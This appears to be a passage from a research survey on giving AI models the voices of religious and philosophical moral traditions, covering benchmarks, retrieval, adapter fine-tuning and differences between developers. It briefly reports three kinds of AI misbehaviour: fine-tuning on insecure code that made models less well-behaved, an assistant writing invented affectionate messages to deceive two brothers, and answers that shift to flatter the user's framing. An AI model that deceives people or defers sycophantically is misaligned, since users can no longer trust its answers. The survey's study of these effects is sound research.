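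The benchmark gives little evidence about how models handle disagreements between jurists, because only five questions required them to compare and reconcile jurists' positions. Elmahjub and colleagues cite an earlier test of Sunni worship rules, FiqhQA, in which GPT-4o answered 56% of questions correctly for the Hanafi school and 37% for the Maliki school. A voice labelled only "Muslim" might therefore lean towards Hanafi rulings without saying so. Some Malaysian scholars recommend that an AI system either state which school it follows or present answers from several.

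### Philosophical theories under changed wording

Philosophical theories have no equivalent of FaithfulBench, but Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether models reason consistently within one theory. They wrote four dilemmas. In one, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child comforts her by saying that he is at the grocery store. For each dilemma, they wrote nine questions, three each in the language of deontology (the ethics of duties and rules), utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Three small open models answered all 36 questions.

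The researchers and a Gemini-based system translated the answers into statements of formal logic about what is obligatory, permitted or possible. They then compared each model's three answers for the same dilemma and theory, two at a time, and counted the pairs that conflicted.

The most striking result, a 78% conflict rate, represents only seven of nine pairs, all from the deontological questions about the woman with dementia. Across all four dilemmas, 9 of 36 pairs conflicted for deontology, 7 for utilitarianism and 3 for virtue ethics.

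Even these figures are hard to interpret, because the prompts only hinted at a theory, without naming it or telling the model to adopt it, and the hints sometimes pointed toward opposite answers. One deontological question described the lie as violating a universal duty to tell the truth. Another described telling the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. A model that agreed with both would contradict itself, but the contradiction would reflect deference to the user rather than a poor grasp of deontology.

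Some of the conflicts are also weak. Llama said in one answer that the morality of the choice depends on motives and consequences, and in another that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues counted this pair as inconsistent because the first statement describes a situation and the second imposes an obligation, but most readers would see both as the same noncommittal answer.

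When told that the lie broke a universal duty, Llama replied that the lie could be "a morally justifiable act of compassion", which contradicts Kant's view. Language about duty was evidently not enough to make the model reason as a Kantian. A better test would tell the model to answer as Kant, keep the facts the same and check whether any rewording of the prompt leads it to approve the lie.

### Retrieval from a tradition's texts

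Instead of relying on what a model remembers, a designer can supply passages from the tradition's own texts. This is called *retrieval*. Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Heterogeneous Debate Engine*, used it to build debates between philosophers for ethics students, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. For our question about the dying patient, their method would prepare Kant's turn as follows:

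1. The system searches a database of philosophical works, including Kant's *Groundwork*, for passages relevant to the question.
2. It consults a graph of Kant's beliefs and values, each with a certainty between 0 and 1. The graphs have 34 entries on average, and about six of these are core beliefs that the debate can't change.
3. It compares the retrieved material with a list of positions that Kant must reject, such as "reducing morality to calculation", and discards anything that conflicts with the list.
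4. The model writes Kant's speech from what remains. A separate profile lists the weaknesses of the opposing school.

We can write the filtering step as

$$M' = M \oplus \{f \in K : f \text{ violates no } n \in N\}$$

where M is the material already in the voice's working memory, K is the retrieved material, N is the list of forbidden positions and ⊕ means "add". A crude filter could also remove too much, including Kant's own remarks on the consequences of lying.

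Masłowski and Chudziak measured "doctrinal accuracy", the share of turns in which a philosopher applied the right theory. Accuracy was 0.51 with ordinary retrieval alone, 0.79 with the opponent profile added, 0.90 with the belief graph and filter added, and 1.00 with all three added. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of the graph and filter, not of retrieval itself.

These numbers come from only eight debates, two for each version of the system. Four philosophers shared ten turns, so each spoke two or three times per debate. A more serious problem is that a turn counted as accurate if it contained at least two keywords from the philosopher's theory, such as "duty" and "categorical imperative" for Kant. A belief graph full of Kantian terms would probably raise that score even if the reasoning stayed the same.

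A speech can contain the keywords "duty" and "categorical imperative" and still approve of lying to a patient: "The doctor has a duty to spare the patient pain, and the categorical imperative commands whatever words will comfort her." Another speech, "If doctors lied whenever it seemed kind, no patient could trust a comforting word," is much closer to Kant's reasoning but contains neither keyword.

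A similar error occurred in Masłowski and Chudziak's trial with students. A single tutor with ordinary retrieval presented pulling the lever in the trolley problem, which kills one person to save five, as the Kantian choice. Masłowski and Chudziak consider this the opposite of Kant's view, but none of the five students who used the tutor noticed.

Kadous and Olsen's results also suggest that having the right texts isn't enough. They tested Ansari, an Islamic assistant that adds retrieval and special instructions to Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the user's faith was unstated, Ansari scored +0.48 and the plain model scored −0.26. But when both had the one-page guide, the plain model scored +0.70 and Ansari scored +0.66. Much of Ansari's advantage seems to have come from its instructions rather than the texts it retrieved.

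In one dilemma, a user wants to reconcile two brothers by falsely telling each that the other has spoken affectionately of him. Ansari retrieved a genuine saying of the Prophet that permits a well-meant untruth to make peace, called the plan highly praiseworthy and wrote the messages. The judges gave this response the lowest score, and Kadous and Olsen say it misapplied a real text. The plain model with the guide refused to invent quotations and suggested truthful messages instead.

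That verdict is open to question, because the saying is about making peace between people, as the user was trying to do. Some jurists might well agree with Ansari. The case still shows that even with an authentic passage, the model has to decide what the passage permits, which is the hardest step.

The choice of a library of texts also favours some members of a tradition over others. Religion Watch's *Is AI learning how to transform religion?* reports the political scientist François Mabille's argument that the texts behind a religious AI act as an "implicit canon". For example, the AI of Turkey's state religious authority, the Diyanet, reproduces official Hanafi teaching. A panel that used such a system for its Muslim voice would hear one state's version of Islam.

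### Whether outsiders can judge faithfulness

In all three religious benchmarks, language models scored the answers against written guidance. A believer could object that a language model cannot certify a voice as faithful, because a tradition's texts need interpreters who belong to it. Many Muslim authorities hold a version of this view. According to Elmahjub and colleagues, Indonesia's Nahdlatul Ulama prohibits chatbots from issuing religious rulings, and classical jurists required anyone issuing such rulings to have moral integrity and understand the circumstances of the case.

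This objection is partly about who has the authority to guide believers. A panel voice doesn't need that authority to describe Hanafi reasoning accurately, just as a non-Muslim historian can explain a ruling without issuing one.

The objection is stronger when it concerns interpretation, because the people who write a rubric can build their own tradition into it. *When AI Is Your Pastor* classes baptism and ordination as secondary doctrines, acknowledges that this reflects Protestant assumptions, and therefore adjusts its scoring for Catholic and Orthodox questions. Kadous and colleagues had language models draft their guidance. The experts who audited three traditions belonged to the research team, and each reviewed a sample of ten dilemmas. The Protestant reviewer pointed out that the team had checked whether its questions were representative by comparing them with two evangelical statements,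 which mainline Protestants wouldn't accept as representing their views.

Some evidence also supports using model judges. Two experts in Islamic law independently graded 140 answers to Elmahjub and colleagues' harder questions. Their agreement was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Overall agreement, including the model judge, was 0.82, so the judge's grades were evidently close to theirs. But the experts and the model were all comparing the answers with reference answers that another expert had taken from the texts. A model can apparently apply a specialist's standard, which is easier than deciding what the standard should be.

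Similarly, in Kadous and colleagues' review of Judaism, the reviewer corrected the guide and the guidance for four dilemmas, but rescoring the answers changed the averages by less than the judges' usual random variation. A few errors in the guidance are therefore unlikely to change the averages much. They could matter more to a committee that hears one voice on one case, because an error might affect that case.

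Members of the tradition can't settle every question either, because they disagree with each other. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues, 2025) proposes that three to five Islamic scholars from different schools, regions and specialisms assess the answers to each prompt, and that researchers measure how much the scholars agree. If the scholars disagreed about the two brothers, a Muslim voice could faithfully defend either position, as long as it acknowledged the other. A model judge that compared responses with a single written answer would mark one of those positions wrong.

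## Fine-tuning on a tradition's texts

Fine-tuning puts a tradition into a model's weights, so the voice doesn't rely on a role instruction that could lose its influence during a long debate. The drawback is that nobody can learn the voice's outlook by reading a prompt, because the outlook depends on which texts someone chose and how training on them changed the model.

### From a corpus to a voice

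Kant's ethical works are the obvious corpus for a Kantian voice, though most Kantians today would want to include two centuries of commentary as well. A Catholic corpus could consist of the Bible, the Catechism, the works of Thomas Aquinas, a century of sermons or a forum where parishioners argue, and each would produce a different Catholic voice.

The simplest training method continues what developers do in pretraining. At each point in the corpus, the model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the token that really follows more likely. Over a text of N tokens, it reduces the average loss

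$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln \Pr(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where x_t is the token at position t. If the model gives "duty" a probability of 0.1 where Kant wrote it, that word adds 2.3 to the sum. Raising the probability to 0.4 cuts this to 0.9.

A model trained this way gets better at continuing Kant's writing, but a panel needs it to answer questions. If asked whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient, it might produce another page of eighteenth-century prose. In an extreme case, Costa and Vicente fine-tuned a DeepSeek model on computer code, and it then answered most ordinary questions with code.

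Training on questions paired with answers avoids this, but someone has to write the answers. Experts are slow and expensive, and answers written by a chat model will reflect that model's outlook. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a model to answer questions without teaching it anything modern. They built each answer from a passage in an old document and rejected any answer that used a word missing from the passage, apart from a short list of function words. Claude Opus wrote questions to fit 1,000 of these answers, and a model trained on those examples then wrote questions for about 288,000 more. The same approach could pair modern questions with Kant's words, as long as Kant had written something relevant.

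The tuned model then needs testing, and its prose is a poor guide to what it has learned. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, built 866 questions from 187 English texts published between 1831 and 1930. Many ask a model to write as a particular kind of author would have written at the time. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on text from the period:

| Score out of 100 | GPT-4.1 | After fine-tuning |
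|---|---|---|
| Style matches the requested date | 65.8 | 98.9 |
| Prose resembles authentic human writing | 11.9 | 88.4 |
| Content of new passages fits the assigned author or character | 44.0 | 53.8 |
| Fills gaps in a passage | 65.6 | 38.9 |
| Answers questions of knowledge and inference | 68.9 | 62.7 |

The style improved greatly. The score for how well the content fitted the assigned context rose by slightly less than the 11 points that Underwood and colleagues treat as a significant difference, and the other two scores fell. GPT-5.4, a newer model without this training, scored 68.0 for content but only 28.1 for human-sounding prose. A committee could easily mistake the tuned model for the more faithful of the two because its prose sounds more human.

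### Adapters

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, so six voices would need six complete models. An adapter leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers, or matrices, that transform one list of numbers into another. For a matrix W, the usual method, LoRA, uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. At a *rank* of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so training sets 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the original.

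The product BA acts as 16 pattern-response pairs. Each row of A measures how strongly the incoming list of numbers matches one pattern, and the corresponding column of B determines what to add to the output when there is a match. B usually starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins with the unmodified model and gradually moves away from it.

One computer can therefore hold a single copy of the model and attach a Kantian adapter for one speech and a Catholic adapter for the next. The voices still share all the original weights, so they will probably have the same gaps in their knowledge and much the same default leaning, except where the training changed that leaning.

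A small adapter can still change behaviour a great deal. When Costa and Vicente trained rank-32 adapters on insecure code, the Qwen3 model's score for well-behaved answers to unrelated questions dropped from 93 to 61 out of 100. The small number of trained weights is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's voice can change. It matters more whether the chosen texts change the voice in the intended way.

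### Religious texts and devout habits

*Six Llamas* (Neuman and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to five religions. It compared an untuned Llama-3.1-8B with five adapters for the same model, trained on Christian, Muslim, Jewish, Hindu and Buddhist texts. According to the research group's page, *Recent Work*, the training material came to 100 million tokens. Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 on about 150,000 times as much, so the adapters probably added few new facts to the model and mostly changed which of its existing ideas became prominent.

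The six models answered 17 moral prompts at ten temperatures. They all agreed on the trolley problem but diverged on contested questions, more so at higher temperatures. The untuned model was the most consistent, at 88.3%.

The growing divergence is weaker evidence of distinct outlooks than it looks. Suppose two adapters have identical leanings, and each answers "no" to a question 90% of the time. Their answers will differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. If a higher temperature reduces "no" to 70% for both, they will differ 42% of the time. As with repeated sampling, only disagreement beyond this random amount is evidence of distinct outlooks. The tuned models were less consistent than the original, so they had more random disagreement to begin with.

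Informed Muslims would have to judge whether the Muslim adapter's answers are faithful, ideally comparing them with answers from the untuned model with a role prompt. The prompted model would be hard to outperform, given how much a one-page guide improved the religious advice that Kadous and colleagues tested.

A smaller experiment used no religious texts. Tekparmak, in *Weird-SFT Religious Behavioral-Attribute LoRA Adapters*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 90 first-person statements per religion. The statements described a devout person's diet, dress, prayer times, use of money and conduct, without stating any values or naming the religion. Each set followed a specific branch, such as Roman Catholicism, Orthodox Judaism or Khalsa Sikhism. Tekparmak also trained one version on all the religions combined, one on secular habits and one on scrambled statements, and ran each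 version with three random seeds.

Six of seven tuned versions stopped presenting themselves as an AI. When asked open questions about their worldview, they answered as a particular human believer, even though the questions mentioned no religion. Fine-tuning on ninety statements about food and prayer seems to have had the same effect as a role prompt, except that the effect is permanent and a role prompt works only while it is in place.

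Fine-tuning changed the model's values much less. On a test of everyday moral judgement, the Jewish version scored 0.050 higher than the original model and the Islamic version 0.042 higher. The direction was consistent across the runs, but Tekparmak doesn't consider the result robustly significant and recommends at least five runs to confirm it. The experiment also adapted a method known to work at roughly 8 billion parameters, but used a smaller model. Because the test is general, a higher score doesn't show that a model has adopted specifically Jewish or Islamic values. A panellist made this way might talk vividly about fasting but still give the same verdicts as the original model.

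### A model of one philosopher

In *Six Llamas*, each adapter stood for a whole religion. An earlier project, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), tried to reproduce one person. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without selecting the best ones.

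Readers then tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51% of the time. Guessing would have succeeded 20% of the time, and the researchers had predicted 80% for the experts. On two questions, experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's.

If an expert either recognises the real answer or guesses at random, the share k of answers recognised satisfies

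$$k+0.2\,(1-k)=0.51$$

which gives a k of about 39%. That was impressive for such an old model, but the experiment tested resemblance. Some of the machine's answers clearly misstated Dennett's views, for example on animal suffering. Even specialists may be slow to notice such errors. Nor does the result show how much of the resemblance came from the fine-tuning, because GPT-3 had presumably met Dennett's ideas in pretraining.

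Dennett was also an easy case because he wrote the whole corpus himself, mostly in one language and from a fairly settled point of view, and could supply the correct answers. A religion's texts have thousands of authors who contradict each other. Suppose a single Protestant adapter is trained on both the Schleitheim Confession, which forbids oaths, and the Thirty-Nine Articles, which allow some. Next-token training teaches the model to continue either text. If asked about an oath with no further context, the model may answer that it is forbidden in one run and allowed in the next. How often it gives each answer depends partly on which side published more. Training a separate adapter for each denomination would avoid this. A label at the start of every training text, such as "Anabaptist, 1527", might also work, because a prompt could repeat the label to select that part of the corpus.

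### Small community models as advisers

Tuned models needn't speak for themselves. In *Modular Pluralism*, which dates from 2024, six small community models write comments on a question, and a larger general model uses their comments to produce the answer. It can do this in three modes:

- In *Overton* mode, named after the range of views that the public considers acceptable, the large model summarises all the comments in one answer.
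- In *steerable* mode, the user names a value or a group. The large model picks the comment that reflects it best and bases its answer on that.
- In *distributional* mode, the large model works out its answer probabilities separately after reading each comment, and the system averages them.

The average in distributional mode is

$$d=\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, d_i$$

where d_i is the set of probabilities after reading comment i and w_i is that community's share of the population. If three comments lead the large model to approve of the doctor's lie with probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and the communities make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the public, the result is 0.40 + 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.51.

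Only the steerable mode produces something like a voice. The Overton mode produces something closer to a summary of different views, and the distributional mode something closer to an opinion poll.

In Overton mode, the method's answers covered 68.5% more of the values relevant to a situation, on average. In a steerable test, ChatGPT had to judge whether a stated value supported an action, opposed it or could do either. It was right 60.0% of the time alone, 65.9% when told to reflect diverse perspectives, and 73.0% with the community models. The method also made post-trained models less certain about dilemmas that are meant to have no clear answer.

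How much the community models helped depended on their training texts. When ChatGPT predicted the most common survey answer in various groups of Americans, adding these models raised its accuracy from 45.7% to 54.0% for political parties, but only from 54.6% to 55.9% for religious groups. This makes sense, because the models were trained on political news and social media. When the researchers added a model trained on descriptions of Asian or African culture, the predicted answers for countries in that region moved 5 to 7% closer to the real ones, while accuracy for other countries stayed about the same. A panel without a Jain model could add one in the same way, without retraining the others.

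The weak point is the large model, which writes the final answer and can leave out comments or add material of its own. A separate program found that only 51.2% of comments implied at least one sentence of the final answer, and that 33.8% of the answers' sentences didn't follow from any comment. Because one sentence was enough for a comment to count as covered, its reasoning may still have been lost. A large model seems likely to soften a Catholic adviser's claim that lying is always wrong, for example. The small models could answer directly instead, but their arguments would be weaker.

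### Whether sacred texts can stand in for a tradition

One objection to training on scripture is that believers read it through commentary, law and custom, which can reverse its apparent meaning. Exodus prescribes an eye for an eye, but the Talmud interprets this as a payment of money. A Jewish voice fine-tuned on the Hebrew Bible alone could therefore quote the verse correctly but misstate Jewish law.

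A designer can reply that the corpus can go beyond scripture to include the Talmud, later rulings and modern sermons. The adapter is also added to a model that has already learned a good deal about how Jews live and argue today. But some of that knowledge comes from outsiders' descriptions, which fine-tuning was supposed to correct. A larger corpus also contains more internal disagreement. Hutchinson (2024), in *Modeling the Sacred*, notes that religions vary by region and absorb local practices, so treating each one as a separate unit can mislead.

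Usable texts are easier to find for some religions than for others. Hutchinson searched the main archive of research on language processing and got at least 1,920 results for "Bible", about 20 for "Talmud", seven for "Tripitaka" (the early Buddhist canon) and none for "Daozang" (the Taoist canon). These are counts of papers, and a text that few papers mention may still be available to anyone who looks for it. But researchers tend to clean and share the texts they use, so a designer will probably find a ready-made Christian corpus but have to assemble a Taoist one.

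Translation causes a different problem. The Bible appeals to researchers because it is available in over 2,000 languages, in careful, free translations that match verse by verse. Hutchinson notes that many translators of religious texts wanted to win converts. In some languages, their work makes up much of the available text. An audit of an early version of MADLAD-400, a collection of web text, found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of 498 languages. JW300, another collection, has about 100,000 sentences in each of 300 languages, mostly from two Jehovah's Witnesses magazines. A model trained on such data to express a small ethnic group's traditional ethics might have learned the group's language largely from missionary texts.

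The choice of translation affects moral questions even within one religion. In the King James Bible, Exodus 20:16 forbids bearing false witness against one's neighbour, which sounds like a rule about court testimony. The Contemporary English Version translates it as "Do not tell lies about others." A voice trained on that wording could apply the commandment directly to a doctor who misinforms a patient.

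A translation made for a missionary purpose can still be suitable. Christians made most Bible translations for Christian use, so their choices belong in a Christian voice. Missionary purpose is a stronger objection when the translators were outsiders to the tradition. Many of the free English versions of Hindu and Buddhist scriptures are Victorian translations whose copyright has expired, and European scholars produced a large share of them.

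Hutchinson also asks whether a religion's followers had a proper part in creating a dataset and agreed to its use. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, trained translation systems on JW300 until lawyers advised in 2023 that this breached copyright. The Jehovah's Witnesses then refused permission. Asking first would also help the builders of a moral panel, since the people who can give a community's consent often know who could check the finished voice.

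Surveys are an alternative to scripture that records what living people think. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, found that GPT-3's moral scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the ratings of English speakers, but only 0.41 with country-by-country answers to the World Values Survey. GPT-3 rated political violence and wife-beating as more acceptable in countries outside the rich West than people there did. Fine-tuning models on survey answers improved their estimates of norms across countries but made their estimates of English speakers' norms less accurate.

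### What fine-tuning can damage

That loss hardly matters if each outlook has its own adapter, since a Hindu voice doesn't need to predict what Americans think. Fine-tuning would do a panel more harm if it made a model worse at playing any character consistently.

Costa and Vicente found that roles became much less consistent even after fine-tuning on harmless, secure code. The share of GPT-4o's ratings at either end of the moral questionnaire's scale also rose from 19% to 48%, although nothing in the code concerned morality. On a personality questionnaire, the same model's extreme answers didn't increase, but its robustness still fell by 57%.

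When repeated answers differed after training on secure code, about 70% of the differences were a single point on the six-point scale. After training on insecure code, around half or more were at least two points, depending on the model. GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave answers at least four points apart to the same question in the same role in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with two after secure code and none before fine-tuning.

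Developers who test only a model's capabilities could easily miss these changes. None of the four models trained on insecure code scored detectably worse on a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects.

Costa and Vicente also looked for the damage inside Qwen3. They recorded its internal activity after prompts for 1,000 different characters and measured how many independent directions the differences between characters occupied. Their measure, the participation ratio, is

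$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where λ_i is the amount of variation along direction i. If the characters differ equally along ten directions, the ratio is 10. If nearly all the variation lies along one direction, it is close to 1, and the characters differ in little more than degree. At the model's final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after insecure code than in the original, and about 3.5% lower after secure code. Harmless training therefore made roles less repeatable without doing much to merge them, at least in this model.

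None of these models was trained on moral or religious texts, so a Catholic corpus could have a smaller or larger effect. In *Six Llamas*, the untuned model was more consistent, as one would expect if religious texts have a similar effect. A designer can limit the effect by using a lower learning rate and larger batches. With those settings, training on sound medical advice reduced robustness by only 26%, though the different data may explain some of the improvement. The designer can also detach an adapter, which restores the original model exactly.

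A model fine-tuned on Catholic texts may still need to play other roles. The designer might add a role prompt asking it to be a Catholic nurse, or another panellist might ask it to state the utilitarian case fairly before answering. Costa and Vicente suggest adding a training goal that keeps the model's answers in other roles close to the originals. They propose it as an experiment with harmful data, but it would suit a moral adapter just as well.

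### Models trained only on old texts

Fine-tuning starts with a model already trained on the modern web. To avoid that influence altogether, a developer has to pretrain a new model on only the chosen texts. No single philosopher and few schools have written enough for this, but there is enough text from a whole period of history.

Luo and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913 and trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters, TypewriterLM. It is much less capable than Olmo 3, which was trained on about a hundred times as much text. When asked about events before 1913, TypewriterLM's best version gave the right year and some correct details 6.2% of the time. It gave some correct details, with or without the right year, for roughly a fifth of the events.

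Some later knowledge got in anyway. The model could answer questions about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to journals that ran from before 1913 until long afterwards, which the library catalogue listed under their first year. Such leaks affected fewer than 1% of the later events tested. Later moral attitudes could have got in the same way, and they are much harder to find because, unlike events, they can't be tied to a specific date.

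Underwood and colleagues compared models of this kind with modern ones in two ways and got opposite results. One comparison measured which of several answers a model rated most probable, and Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931, did best. It gave the authentic answer the highest probability on 39.5% of gap-filling questions, compared with 10.8% for a modern Qwen model more than five times its size. A small Qwen model fine-tuned on period text reached 36.2%, but on passages written for a particular context it scored only 14.9%, compared with Talkie's 24.9%. Fine-tuning seems to provide only part of what a model gains from pretraining on old text.

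When the models had to write their own answers, Talkie did far worse. Its passages scored at most 32.9 for fitting their context, compared with 71.7 for GPT-5.6. The modern models instead exaggerated whatever now seems quaint about the past. Their nineteenth-century characters said "thee" and "thou" in the wrong places, and the women could be absurdly pious.

Underwood and colleagues suspect that models need to reflect more, rather than know less, to avoid caricature. Modern reasoning models picked the authentic answer 71 to 84% of the time when it was shown next to one of their own failed answers. A panel could use this ability by having a model write several drafts in a given voice and reject those that read like pastiche.

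A single period also contains conflicting views. One *Chronologic* question asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India. A colonial government commission of 1882 called his advocacy decisive, but in 1922 the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu credited Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's memorandum. Both answers are authentic, and a model trained on the whole period could give either, so even a model that knows its period well has to be told whose view to give. When Underwood and colleagues paired questions with the wrong author or setting, GPT-5.4's score for fitting passages dropped from 68.0 to 54.3.

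A model trained on old books can show which arguments came readily to people who published at the time, with less interference from hindsight. It can't represent people who never got into print. Luo and colleagues drew nearly 98% of their text from Harvard's library collections, and describe the result as "one possible 1913 worldview". Such a model is also the wrong source for a tradition as it stands today. A Catholic voice from 1913 would predate the Second Vatican Council by half a century and the current Catechism by almost eighty years.

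A 1913 model might give an answer about the dying patient that a modern one would not. The American Medical Association's first code of ethics, from 1847, advised physicians against making "gloomy prognostications", so the model might well treat a doctor's silence as ordinary good practice. It could not give a view on Zohny's ventilators until somebody explained the machines to it, and the explanation would have to come from the present.

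## How much models from different developers differ in moral outlook

Collecting a tradition's texts and training on them takes a lot of work. A designer can avoid it by running each voice on a different developer's finished model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. How much the voices differ then depends on choices the developers made for other reasons.

### Reasons to expect differences, and reasons not to

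Developers filter pretraining text differently, hire different people to rate answers, and write different principles for their models to follow. If one company's raters preferred frankness and another's preferred tact, the two models might well give our doctor different advice about the dying patient.

But developers make many of these choices in similar ways. They train on much of the same web text, including the same arguments about lying, and they all want a polite, helpful and cautious assistant. Some also train on other models' output, as happened with Olmo 3 Think, and a model trained this way can pick up the other models' leanings as well as their skills. A comparison of pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions, summarized in *Recent Work*, found that fine-tuning generally made the answers more liberal. Post-training at different companies therefore seems to push models in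 a similar direction.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had models write more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user about to face the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and the researchers scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). At least two models clearly disagreed on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on over 70,000.

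For most values, the models' priorities differed by developer. Claude models prioritized ethical responsibility, Gemini emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok efficiency. The pattern was more mixed for some values, including social equity and justice.

These counts overstate how often a panel would disagree, because the researchers wanted requests that force a choice and rewrote many of them to favour one side. They also used one score per model for each value, so the counts include some random variation between samples.

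Models that share written principles can still disagree. OpenAI trains its models to follow one public document, the Model Spec, yet five of its models disagreed strongly on 26,295 requests, not counting near-duplicates. When Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether answers complied with the Model Spec, any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time. Models from different developers might also interpret the Catechism differently, so a Catholic voice could change with its base model even if its source text stayed the same.

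### Which values count for more

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models from six developers to rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 to 4 for how wrong the act was. Psychologists had already shown the descriptions to a representative sample of Americans. Most describe an act that violates one moral foundation. In a loyalty item, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. In an authority item, a girl ignores her father's orders and takes the car after her curfew.

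Models from the same developer tended to cluster. OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 formed the most distinct group, and they rated disloyalty as especially minor. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI came closer to the American average. Only Meta's and xAI's models treated mere breaches of convention, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone, at least as seriously as people did.

On average, the developers' models also shared a tendency to rate violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average in this direction. Answers from a panel of each developer's strongest model would therefore probably contain a lot about harm and fairness and rather little about reverence or obedience. Role prompts can do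 better than such a panel at representing concern for authority and purity, since one of Costa and colleagues' roles raised the ratings for both far above the models' defaults.

Kirgis calls these findings preliminary. The questionnaire is short, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the comparison doesn't show whether the clusters come from pretraining or post-training. One untested explanation for the low loyalty ratings is that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly.

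### How often the verdicts differ

Models can weigh values differently and still reach the same verdict. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave models from five developers 100 scenarios, including trolley problems, conflicts of loyalty and current disputes such as editing the genes of embryos. Each model answered three times, and Madur took the majority verdict. All five models agreed on 79 scenarios, and agreement on the other 21 was close to chance.

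The result for the 21 scenarios is less dramatic than it sounds, because Madur selected them for having at least one dissenter. Five models form ten pairs. Six pairs agree when one model dissents, and four agree when the models split three to two. The average was 5.4, which implies that about 15 of the 21 scenarios had a lone dissenter and that the models split three to two on only about six scenarios in a hundred. Half of all the scenarios are variants of 20 basic cases, so the test covers fewer distinct situations than the total suggests.

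Everyday disputes seem to divide models more. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) reports how often 13 models blamed the person who posted a dispute on the Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues used. In English, the share ran from 27.5% for Nemotron to 54.9% for Ernie, compared with 53.6% for people, so those two models must have disagreed on at least 27% of the disputes. But when both the disputes and the reasoning were in Chinese, Ernie's share fell to 30.9%, a drop almost as large as the widest gap between models in English.

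High agreement between models is easy to confuse with high agreement between models and people. Machidon and colleagues measured both:

| | Leading models with each other | People with each other | Models with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 91% | 88% | 88–89% |
| Overlap in principles, everyday wrongdoing | 0.687 | 0.420 | 0.350 |
| Overlap in principles, duties and excuses | 0.478 | 0.265 | 0.235 |
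| Same reason, questions of justice | 76% | 73% | 65% |

The leading models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. The top figure in the last column compares each of them with the majority of three people, which is easier to match than a single person. The other figures in that column also include four smaller open models.

The first column matters most for a mixed panel. Models from three developers agreed with one another slightly more than people did on verdicts, and much more on principles. The people came from similar Central European backgrounds, so a more varied group would probably have disagreed more, widening the gap.

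Sometimes the models agreed on a verdict that none of the people gave. In one item, a man who has sold a customer a nice truck says he deserves good publicity in return. All the human annotators judged this reasonable, but all three leading models judged it unreasonable. Consulting all three models would therefore have missed the view that every annotator held.

### Religion as a test of shared gaps

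Mixing base models can't supply an outlook that all of them leave out. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, asked 27 models 150 everyday questions that don't mention religion, such as how to practise forgiveness or whether friends may lie to each other. On average, 8.4% of answers brought up religion in any way, even by suggesting prayer or a talk with a rabbi. Most models were close to 10%, with Grok 4.20 a clear exception. When 1,125 American adults rated whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion, the average response was about "maybe".

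The researchers' choice of questions exaggerates this gap. They started with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which models and people differed most. That removed many questions on which models do bring up religion, which lowers every model's score and makes the models look more alike. The two scales also measure different things, since people rated their expectations and the models' scores record behaviour.

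People's expectations aren't always a good standard either. For example, many people expected an answer about the age of the universe to mention religion. The full set of 343 questions provides better evidence, and across it the models' mentions of religion correlated only weakly with people's expectations (0.26).

Kadous and colleagues' results suggest that a role prompt can largely correct this omission. But a voice that has no religious role, or that has drifted back to its default, will probably leave religion out whichever company made its model.

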